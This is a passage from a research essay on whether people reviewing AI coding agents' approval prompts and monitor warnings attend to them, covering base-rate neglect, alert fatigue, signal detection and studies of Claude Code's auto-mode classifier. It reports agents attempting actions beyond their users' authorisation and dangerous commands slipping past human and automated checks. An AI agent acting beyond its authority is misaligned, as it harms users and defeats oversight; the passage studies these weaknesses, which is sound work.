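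The results on whether counts help partly support both sides. An illusion that more than doubles or halves with the wording of the question is much less stable than the Müller-Lyer lines. But about three quarters of the Nairobi students still got the easier version wrong, so a designer who replaced "15.4%" with "90 out of 585" couldn't assume that every reviewer would reason correctly. However, a display that gives the answer outright, in either form, leaves the reviewer less to work out than these puzzles did.

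Gigerenzer has since extended his criticism to how the research is used. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) disputes the view that people can hardly learn to deal with risk and that authorities therefore need to steer their choices. Gigerenzer's *The Rationality Wars* adds that Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory of rational choice behind Bayesian updating, rejected the idea that it was a universal standard for decisions. Savage thought it suited "small worlds", in which a person knows every possible outcome in advance. The table of 10,000 commands is a small world, but a server running a new agent is not, because nobody has catalogued the agent's mistakes. Nobody would know the monitor's hit rate there, so 15.4% would not be the correct answer.

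### Three defences of the rational model

Milton Friedman offered the best-known defence in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), before most of this evidence existed. He argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiards player doesn't solve equations for angles and friction, but a theorist can predict the shots well by assuming that the player does. A developer could likewise behave as if applying Bayes' rule without knowing it. On this view, an experiment in which developers state the wrong probability doesn't count against the theory, provided that they open the right folders.

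The defence is strongest where something trains people to act as the model predicts, or removes those who don't. Of Friedman's two main examples, the billiards player learns from seeing where every ball goes, and the business firm goes bankrupt if it strays too far from maximising profit. But a developer who wrongly approves a deletion may learn of the mistake months later, if at all, and may keep the job either way. Gigerenzer notes in *The Bias Bias* that economists have also tended to trust in rationality in the aggregate, on the grounds that one person's errors offset another's. When there is only one reviewer, no one else's errors can offset theirs, and a bias that most reviewers share doesn't cancel out even across a group.

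The second defence is learning. One-off puzzles give people no chance to improve, but a reviewer who opens every flagged folder will find something wrong in about 15 out of 100 and can learn the figure without any mathematics. This works only as long as the reviewer keeps checking. At these rates, there is a 19% chance that the first ten warnings are all false alarms. A reviewer who gave up then would stop collecting the evidence that could correct the mistake, and might believe for years that the monitor is worthless, despite having reasoned quite well from what they had seen.

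The third defence is rational inattention, a theory the economist Christopher Sims developed in the early 2000s. In his models, people can't take in all the information available to them, so they choose what to notice, and information takes more attention the more it reduces their uncertainty. Ignoring a warning can therefore be optimal.

Under the stakes used so far, the monitor saves the company the equivalent of 8,415 checks over 10,000 commands, or about 0.84 of a check per command. If looking for the red line took more effort than that each time, the developer would do better to ignore the monitor, but a glance usually takes much less. However, a developer whose own threshold is 20% would not open a folder at 15.4%. The warning can't change that decision, so any effort spent reading it is wasted, and to an observer this developer looks the same as a careless one.

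Nobody observes the cost of attention directly, so the theory's defenders can excuse any amount of inattention after the fact by assuming a high enough cost. Gigerenzer finds a similar weakness in representativeness. An experimenter can test the theory by raising the stakes. People should then attend more closely and, if inattention caused their errors, make fewer of them.

### Raising the stakes a hundredfold

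Enke and colleagues ran such a test in 2019 with 1,236 students at the University of Nairobi. They chose Nairobi because they could afford to offer a large sample of capable students there more than a month's income for a right answer. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two of a different type for a bonus of either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130). The experimenters assigned the bonus size at random by session and paid the bonus on one of the two questions.

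Besides the base-rate problems, they used three standard tests. The cognitive reflection test has questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to find out whether someone has broken a rule. The abstract version is about numbers and colours, and the familiar one is about under-age drinking. In the anchoring task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number based on their phone number and year of birth.

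| | Extra time per question with the high bonus | Correct with the standard bonus | Change with the high bonus, in percentage points | Largest rise consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, as probabilities | 142 seconds | 11% | −3 | 4 |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 191 seconds | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Card task, abstract | 52 seconds | 19% | −5 | 3 |
| Card task, familiar | 29 seconds | 59% | +3 | 14 |
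| Cognitive reflection test | 56 seconds | 38% | +10 | 18 |

Students took about 40% longer when the bonus was high, so they noticed the money and believed it was real. But only their scores on the cognitive reflection test improved by a statistically significant amount. In the anchoring task, the irrelevant number pulled estimates about as strongly as it did when the bonus was lower. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. This group expected performance to improve by about 25% from no bonus to the standard bonus, and by another 25% from the standard bonus to the high one.

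This is strong evidence against the view that people make such errors because too little is at stake. Enke and colleagues also see it as casting doubt on rational inattention, and cite a model that treats anchoring as a rational use of limited mental resources and predicts a weaker effect when rewards are higher. A defender of rational inattention could answer that thinking longer wasn't worth the trouble, since an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more chance of getting it right. But one percent of the 13,000 shillings at stake is 130, or 65 after allowing for the even chance that the question didn't count. That is about a sixth of a day's income for the median student, for one minute's work, and no student used all the time available. This estimate is rough because the gain per minute is a correlation across several kinds of task. Still, thinking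 would have to be remarkably burdensome to justify stopping when they did.

A simpler explanation is that they thought they had finished. On a scale from 0 to 7, students rated their confidence in their base-rate answers at 5.3 on average, though most of the answers were wrong. Enke and colleagues suggest that these problems require the right way of looking at them, and that more effort doesn't easily produce it. The exception is consistent with this, because a second look can easily disprove the wrong answer. A student who tries out 10 shillings for the ball finds that the bat must cost 110 and the total comes to 120, which is too much.

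The developer's work includes both kinds of problem. Estimating how likely a flagged command is to be harmful resembles the base-rate task, while opening a folder and reading the dates is closer to adding up the prices of the bat and the ball. Higher stakes might get a developer to check more folders without making the estimate any more accurate. The experiment can't confirm this, because its participants had no folders to check. It also provides little evidence about learning, since the students answered two questions of each type and received no feedback between them.

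### Predictions for a reviewer who sees many warnings

After the agent has issued 10,000 commands, the developer has seen 585 warnings, 90 of them correct. If people learn as economists expect, a developer who has been opening the folders will have a good idea of how often the monitor is right, and will decide whether to check based on the stakes. The theory of rational inattention predicts that the developer will read warnings closely only where they could change the decision, and will start reading them again when a new project makes mistakes more serious.

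Followers of Kahneman and Tversky would expect the developer's estimate to remain systematically wrong and to depend on whatever comes to mind most easily, such as last week's deleted database. They would not expect a lecture on base rates to help much. Gigerenzer's approach gives more reason for hope, because a reviewer who sees cases one at a time is already working with counts, and a simple rule such as checking every red line may work well, at least until the environment changes.

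Changing the environment can also distinguish some of these accounts. Suppose the agent improves until only 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor keeps its hit and false-alarm rates, and the company tells the developer about the improvement. The warnings look the same and are nearly as frequent. If a warning is worth checking only when the chance of harm is at least 1%, a developer who reasons by Bayes' rule stops checking, while one who neglects the base rate keeps opening every folder. A developer who had already stopped opening folders before the change was either too conservative, misinformed about the monitor, unwilling to bear the company's costs, or no longer reading the warnings.

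## Whether reviewers still read warnings after many of them

Under the rational model, the developer on the company server will read the 586th red line as attentively as the first. Two long-studied weaknesses of attention make this doubtful. One is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often it repeats. The other is the decline of vigilance, in which people become worse at noticing a rare signal the longer they watch for it.

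### Habituation and the decline of vigilance

Thompson and Spencer (1966), in *Habituation*, described the first of these in cats whose spinal cords they had cut, so that the brain could play no part. When they gave repeated mild shocks to the skin of a hind leg, the leg drew back less and less. The response returned to normal after a rest, and a single strong stimulus could also restore it, so the muscle had not just tired. A response can therefore fade without any decision to ignore the signal. Reading is very different from a spinal reflex, but if red lines work similarly, the developer could stop noticing them while still believing that the monitor is useful.

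Researchers began studying vigilance during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing targets late in their watches. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular jumps. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and did no better after that. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective visual attention comes from this research.

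Frequent warnings encourage habituation. A monitor that warns twice a month avoids this, but it leaves the developer in much the same position as Mackworth's watchers, waiting for something that hardly ever happens. An approval prompt at least requires a click, though people can click without reading.

### Alerts that physicians override

Hospitals have decades of experience with this problem. Prescribing software compares each order with the patient's record and shows an alert if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug. The physician can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, covers 23 studies that counted overrides and also had raters judge whether they were appropriate. The average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that raters considered appropriate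 ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Both varied with the type of alert:

| Type of alert | Alerts that physicians overrode | Overrides that raters judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The wide ranges could come from differences between the alert systems or in what each study counted as appropriate. Careless judging doesn't explain them, because raters within a study agreed closely. Readers can conclude little from a high override rate alone. In one study, for example, physicians overrode 93% of dose alerts and were right to do so nearly nine times out of ten.

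*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers three years of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. The 584 prescribers in the study overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts (78.2%). The researchers reviewed patient records for 289 of the overrides and judged 85 appropriate, mostly because the drop in the patient's kidney function was temporary. The 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode an average of 70%.

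Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in patients. A physician who treats many people with kidney disease sees more alerts and may also know better when to dismiss one. However, the 25 most frequent overriders had appropriate reasons slightly less often than the others, which suggests that better judgment is not the whole explanation.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts about 20 medications whose alerts physicians often overrode, and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. By the c/L rule, investigating such an alert is worthwhile if missing a relevant one is at least 14 times as bad as the effort of a check. Missing a warning of serious harm to a patient could easily be that bad, but a relevant alert may concern something much milder. The researchers chose these medications because they expected the alerts about them to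 be less relevant, so the hospital's alerts as a whole were probably more relevant than these.

Hospital logs record what the physician did with the alert, not whether they read it. A physician who reads a warning but disbelieves it after many false alarms leaves the same record as one who never looked.

### Security warnings in web browsers

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested the common claim that people click through every security warning, using more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who shared their usage data. Users continued past 7% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23% in Chrome. For warnings about phishing sites, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords, the figures were 9% and 18%. But when the browser could not verify a site's security certificate, users continued 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

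Certificate warnings often came from harmless configuration mistakes by the site's owner, so many of the clicks past them were probably sensible. Nobody can say how many, as the hospital raters could for their cases, because the data don't record whether each site was safe. Part of the gap between the browsers may also come from how clicks were counted. Firefox could remember an exception for a site and stop showing the warning, so its figures left out repeat visits to trusted sites, while Chrome users had to click again.

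An experimenter can test reading more directly by changing a message and seeing who reacts. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people respond to the same dialog box repeatedly and then changed its text. With the plain version of the box, people were about a third as likely to respond to the change after many repetitions as after few. The box wasn't about danger, so people couldn't have learned that it was a poor guide to danger. This makes the experiment better evidence of habituation than the override rates are.

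### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, arranged a similar substitution with approval prompts from its AI coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask for permission before running most commands. In August 2026 the company announced that it would make "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, an AI classifier examines actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment the company used to support the change.

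A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one routine prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text was different. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements in each direction, from which the rest of the table follows:

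| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| All dangerous commands | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Counting the testers' refusals as well as the classifier's blocks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked, so commands that were hard for the classifier to recognise may also have been hard for people.

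Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce such a decline. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If those who got through 50 prompts were faster or less careful from the start, that would explain some of the decline. Habituation during the session also can't explain why about 83% of testers approved dangerous commands that came early. They may have brought the habit of approving from other software, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared.

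Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing human approvals with its own classifier. Its article does not reproduce the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. It also doesn't give the number of safe commands that the testers refused, or that the classifier would have blocked, in the experiment, and the catch rates mean little without those numbers. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 from employees' ordinary work, which is somewhat reassuring. But the classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Anthropic wrote there that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

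The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they probably took less care than a developer would on a company server, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The figure of 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what people do at work, even if the experiment counted the refusals perfectly. The prompt also didn't mark the dangerous command as unusual, so the experiment shows how often people notice a danger in a series of identical boxes without a cue like the developer's red line.

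Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted the main finding. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) called confirmation fatigue real but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

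Anthropic also compared the two modes in ordinary use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the severity of the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work and habits. The comparison suggests that manual approval is weak even when users have something to lose, but it can't show how much of the difference came from unread prompts.

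### How much of a 97% approval rate is rational

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they read them. Anthropic says such a high rate suggests that many users are clicking by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts concern a harmful command. A perfect reviewer would read every prompt, refuse those 10 and approve the other 99%, which is more than real users approve. The 30 prompts that real users refuse could include anywhere from none to all 10 of the harmful commands.

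As with Firefox's stored exceptions, the rate also leaves out commands for which people have turned off the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval before starting work. A careful reader would reject plans more often than routine commands, because a plan contains many choices the user might want to change. Still, the contrast shows that users had not stopped reviewing the agent's proposals altogether. They may have been saving their attention for the decisions where it was most likely to matter, as the theory of rational inattention predicts.

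The dangerous command is different because its text gives the reader nearly all the evidence needed. Suppose only 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, but this particular command is 100,000 times as likely to appear in a harmful case as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, someone who reads it should put the chance of harm at 91%. The rarity of harm therefore can't explain why someone would approve this command after reading and understanding it, though it can explain why a reviewer approves nearly everything. The 910 testers who approved it must have failed to read it, failed to understand it or had no reason to care about the harm.

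Whether it is rational to skip a prompt depends on how often commands are harmful and how much damage they could do. If reading a prompt takes three seconds and 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer spends a little over eight hours reading for each harmful command. That is worthwhile if the damage would take more than a day's work to repair, as deleting a production database easily could. A tester in a simulated environment would lose nothing, so skipping the text could be rational for the tester, even though it would be reckless for a developer working on a production system.

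A rational reviewer would also learn from a run of safe commands, which could explain some of the decline during a session. But a reviewer can learn very little about rare events from 50 prompts. Someone who began with no idea how common harmful commands were should still, after 50 safe ones, put the chance that the next is harmful at about 1 in 52. Reading 52 prompts at three seconds each takes under three minutes, so the run of safe prompts wouldn't give a developer with a real server a good reason to stop reading. A developer who already knew from long experience that harm was much rarer might have a good reason, but would have had it from the start of the session.

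### Developers who supervise software agents

Surveys of working developers avoid the artificial setting, although people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the speed benefit disappears when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

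About three quarters of them said they check more carefully when the agent asks to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. These adjustments roughly follow the c/L rule. But reviewers who have stopped looking can't make them, because they can't tell an unexpected request from a routine one.

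Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a similar gap between types of work in a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026. Overall, 64% said that they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among the others. The share who often approved an action without close review was highest for access to the internet or connected tools, at 36%, and lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files, at 21%. Developers can therefore review code carefully and still approve the commands that produced it without close review. Reviewing the code may not reveal a harmful command, because a command that deletes a folder or sends a password elsewhere may leave no trace there.

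Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. People who use agents more might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval might also cause the incidents that developers know about. Whatever the cause, general awareness of danger was evidently not enough to make people review actions closely. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unreviewed approvals than the others for six of the seven types of action.

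Supervising agents also competes with users' other work for their attention. In the same survey, 63% of respondents rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, even though most said that agents reduced their workload. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to pursue their own goals while judging each of the agent's steps. Parasuraman and Manzey expected complacency in this situation.

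Some developers may be moving from approving each of an AI agent's steps to intervening when something goes wrong. Anthropic's usage data show that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by about their 750th session. Over the same period, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupt rises from about 5% to about 9%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives more weight to how small the increase in interruptions is. Part of that increase could also result from the rise in automatic approval, because users who approve each step can refuse one instead of interrupting.

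Interviews suggest that few people watch closely enough to intervene in time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company as the researchers. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Those who opened the logs mostly glanced at them, and they did their real checking after the agent had finished. This was less risky because they usually gave agents small tasks with results that were easy to inspect. Agents have since taken on longer tasks, and checking afterward doesn't help if an agent has deleted something that can't be recovered.

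### When reading the prompt is not enough

Some prompts give even a careful reader little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products on the market show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of a command to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but could contain anything. Human review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A developer who learns that the text rarely helps has a good reason to stop reading it, and will then miss even obviously dangerous commands.

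People did much better in an experiment with clearer descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked about 60% of those 7 and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

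That is more than four times the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers, but the task was easier because each prompt described the action in plain language, there were only 18 prompts, and more than a third concerned something the assistant should not have done. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers might welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

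Another 44 participants saw only ten prompts, because an AI model approved eight of the required actions itself. It passed on all seven actions that went beyond the task, so 70% of the prompts concerned such an action, compared with 39% when people had to decide on everything. Each prompt was therefore a kind of warning. Participants who understood this should have become more suspicious, and ten prompts gave them little time to habituate. The group still approved 46% of the seven actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts.

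## Whether reviewers believe a warning as much as they should

In Yan's experiment, people approved about as many of the assistant's unwanted actions whether or not most prompts concerned such actions. They may have read every prompt without realising how suspicious they should have been. A rational reviewer knows how often warnings are right and uses Bayes' rule to combine that with other evidence. Real reviewers can reason correctly from a mistaken idea of how often warnings are right, or know the true rate and still draw the wrong conclusion.

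### Sensitivity and response criterion

Signal detection theory describes any detector, human or automated, by its sensitivity, which is how well it separates harmful cases from safe ones, and its response criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before it responds. For example, a monitor might score each command for suspicious features and show a red line when the score passes a threshold, which is its criterion. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (2026) explains that lowering the threshold reduces missed dangers but produces more false alarms.

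The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of harmful and safe cases, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H and F are the hit rate and false-alarm rate, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The monitor on the company server, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, has a d′ of about 2.9. Its designers can move the threshold without improving the monitor at all. For 10,000 commands, 100 of them harmful, three thresholds would give these results:

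| Threshold | Harmful commands flagged | False alarms | Chance of harm after a warning | Chance of harm without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 1,980 | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| As before | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| High | 64 | 50 | 56% | 0.37% |

In 1985, Sorkin and Woods applied the theory to an automated monitor and a person working as one system. They argued that the best threshold for the monitor alone may not be the best for the pair. The table shows how this can happen. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 checks. If the developer checks every flagged command, the middle threshold is the best of the three, because its checks and misses together are as bad as 1,585 checks, compared with about 2,300 for the low threshold and 3,700 for the high one. But a developer who checks only when the chance of harm is above 20% would ignore every warning from the middle-threshold monitor. The same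 developer would heed the high-threshold monitor and could stop 64 harmful commands.

### Compliance and reliance

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) found that people did not make the best use of a warning system, whether or not its warnings were valid. The results suggested two kinds of trust, one in the system's warnings and one in the absence of a warning. Meyer called the corresponding behaviours compliance and reliance, and developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

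False alarms should mostly affect compliance. If the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 20% and its hit rate stayed at 90%, the chance of harm after a warning would fall from 15.4% to 4.3%, while the chance of harm without a warning would hardly change, from 0.11% to 0.13%. Misses should mostly affect reliance. If the hit rate fell from 90% to 60% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the chance of harm without a warning would quadruple, from 0.11% to 0.42%, while the chance of harm after a warning would fall only from 15.4% to 10.8%.

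*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people's compliance and reliance are independent. Thirty-two students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for system failures, which happened in half of the trials. One group had no aid, and a second had a perfect one. A third group had an aid that caught every failure but also sounded in 80% of the trials without a failure. A fourth had an aid that never gave a false alarm but missed 80% of the failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

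| | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silent trials that contained a failure | 0 of 8 | 32 of 72 |
| Average time to respond to a true alarm | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Share of the aid's errors that students went along with | 35% | 5% |
| Tracking error before any alarm or failure | 243 | 182 |

The misses damaged only reliance. Students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge more, but they responded to alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid. The false alarms damaged both reliance and compliance. Students with that aid responded slowly to alarms, and when the alarm was silent they followed the target worse than those with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were checking the gauge unnecessarily.

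The slow response is not evidence of a bias. An alarm that sounds for every failure and for 80% of everything else multiplies the odds of a failure by only 1.25, so it raised the chance from 50% to 56%. With so small an increase, it makes sense to check the gauge before acting. Watching the gauge during silence is harder to justify, because silence from this aid always meant that nothing was wrong. Dixon and colleagues point out that the students responded more slowly to alarms, which suggests they weren't watching the gauge to get a head start on the next one. Another possible explanation they give is that false alarms are obvious and annoying, whereas misses can pass unnoticed, so people who hear many false alarms come to regard the aid as generally poor.

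The experiment doesn't establish that false alarms are always worse, because it had only about eight people in each group and an extreme rate of false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, and concludes that systems prone to misses are the ones that hurt performance. If so, a designer who raises the threshold to cut false alarms would lose some of that improvement.

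### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

People who hear many false alarms respond less to the next alarm. When dangers are rare, even a good monitor's warnings are mostly false, and Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how much less people respond to alarms when fewer of them are true. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. About 10% used an all-or-none strategy, answering nearly every alarm or hardly any.

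Matching is right less often than a fixed rule of answering every alarm when most are true and ignoring every alarm when most are false. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and a person can't tell which ones. Answering all of them is right 75% of the time. Answering a random 75% is right when the person answers a true alarm (0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%) or ignores a false one (0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%), for a total of 62.5%. When only 25% are true, ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time and matching is again right 62.5% of the time. The two strategies do equally well only when half, all or none of the alarms are true.

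In these figures, a missed danger and a wasted response count as equally bad. On the server, where a miss is as bad as 100 checks, matching is far more damaging. A developer who matched would open 15.4% of the 585 flagged folders, or 90 of them, and find about 14 of the 90 harmful commands. Together, the misses and checks would be as bad as about 8,700 checks, compared with 1,585 if the developer opened every flagged folder. If a check is worthwhile for one warning, it is worthwhile for every other warning that looks the same. Opening only some folders makes sense when the developer can tell which warnings are more likely to be right.

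The students responded to alarms more often when a larger share of them were true, so they must have roughly known that share. They therefore met the rational model's second assumption, that the reviewer knows how often warnings are right, but they didn't turn that knowledge into a sensible rule. If 15% of a monitor's warnings have been right, a reviewer who matches their response rate to that record will ignore 85% of them. Giving reviewers the monitor's record may therefore help less than a designer would hope.

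### Whether an unreliable aid is worse than none

People may respond so badly to poor warnings that an unreliable aid leaves them worse off than having no aid. In a much-cited 2007 paper, Wickens and Dixon estimated that this happens when the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. They used 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made a statistically significant difference and in which direction. A line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

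*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. It dropped studies without a proper comparison, added newer ones and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, which depends heavily on how many people took part. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 65%, close to the earlier estimate, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies showed harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, the line would not have crossed at all.

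Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, later tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance, but the 60% aid did not. This fits the idea that poor aids are of little use, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they do harm.

A larger problem with the 70% rule is that it measures reliability as the share of all cases the aid gets right, including the safe cases it correctly ignores. By this measure the monitor on the server is 95% reliable, even though 85% of its warnings are false. A monitor that never warned would be 99% reliable. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the air-traffic software. It passed 65% when they counted the many aircraft pairs it had correctly left alone, and fell short when they left those pairs out. They also found no dependable link between an aid's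 benefit and the share of its alerts that were true, so they could not offer a better cut-off. For rare harms, the 70% rule is almost no help in judging whether a reviewer is better off with the monitor.

People also get too little from good aids. Bartlett and McCarley compared their participants' performance with the best possible from combining their own answers with the aid's. Participants came close to that standard with the 60% aid, because the best strategy was to give it little weight and they tended to do so anyway. They fell further behind as the aid became more reliable. McCarley (2020) found the same with an aid whose d′ was 3, about as sensitive as the developer's monitor. Teams of a person and the aid did little better than the least efficient strategies he modelled, and they used their combined information less efficiently than pairs of people did.

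A "sluggish" strategy, which *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) traces to research from 1985, could produce this result. People using it lower their own criterion for reporting a problem when the aid reports one and raise it when the aid reports none, but they don't move it far enough. This is conservatism in Edwards's sense, with the aid's answer as the evidence that people underweight.

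### Radiologists and an AI's predictions

Students who watch artificial gauges for an hour have no expertise to weigh against the aid's advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The AI was a model that Stanford researchers had published in 2019, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Newer models may well read X-rays better, but the experiment tested how experts weigh a prediction. The radiologists had good reason to take this model's predictions seriously, since it turned out to be more accurate than 78% of them.

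The radiologists read past cases from a set of 324 Stanford patients. They saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI gave a probability for each condition it could detect, such as a 30% chance of airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. The radiologists moved a slider to give their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest specialists read the same cases, and their average opinion served as the correct answer.

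Most of the radiologists saw each case only once. To see how the AI changed individual radiologists' judgments, Agarwal and colleagues had 33 others read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the cases. Another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. Before starting, every participant saw data on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output, and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly.

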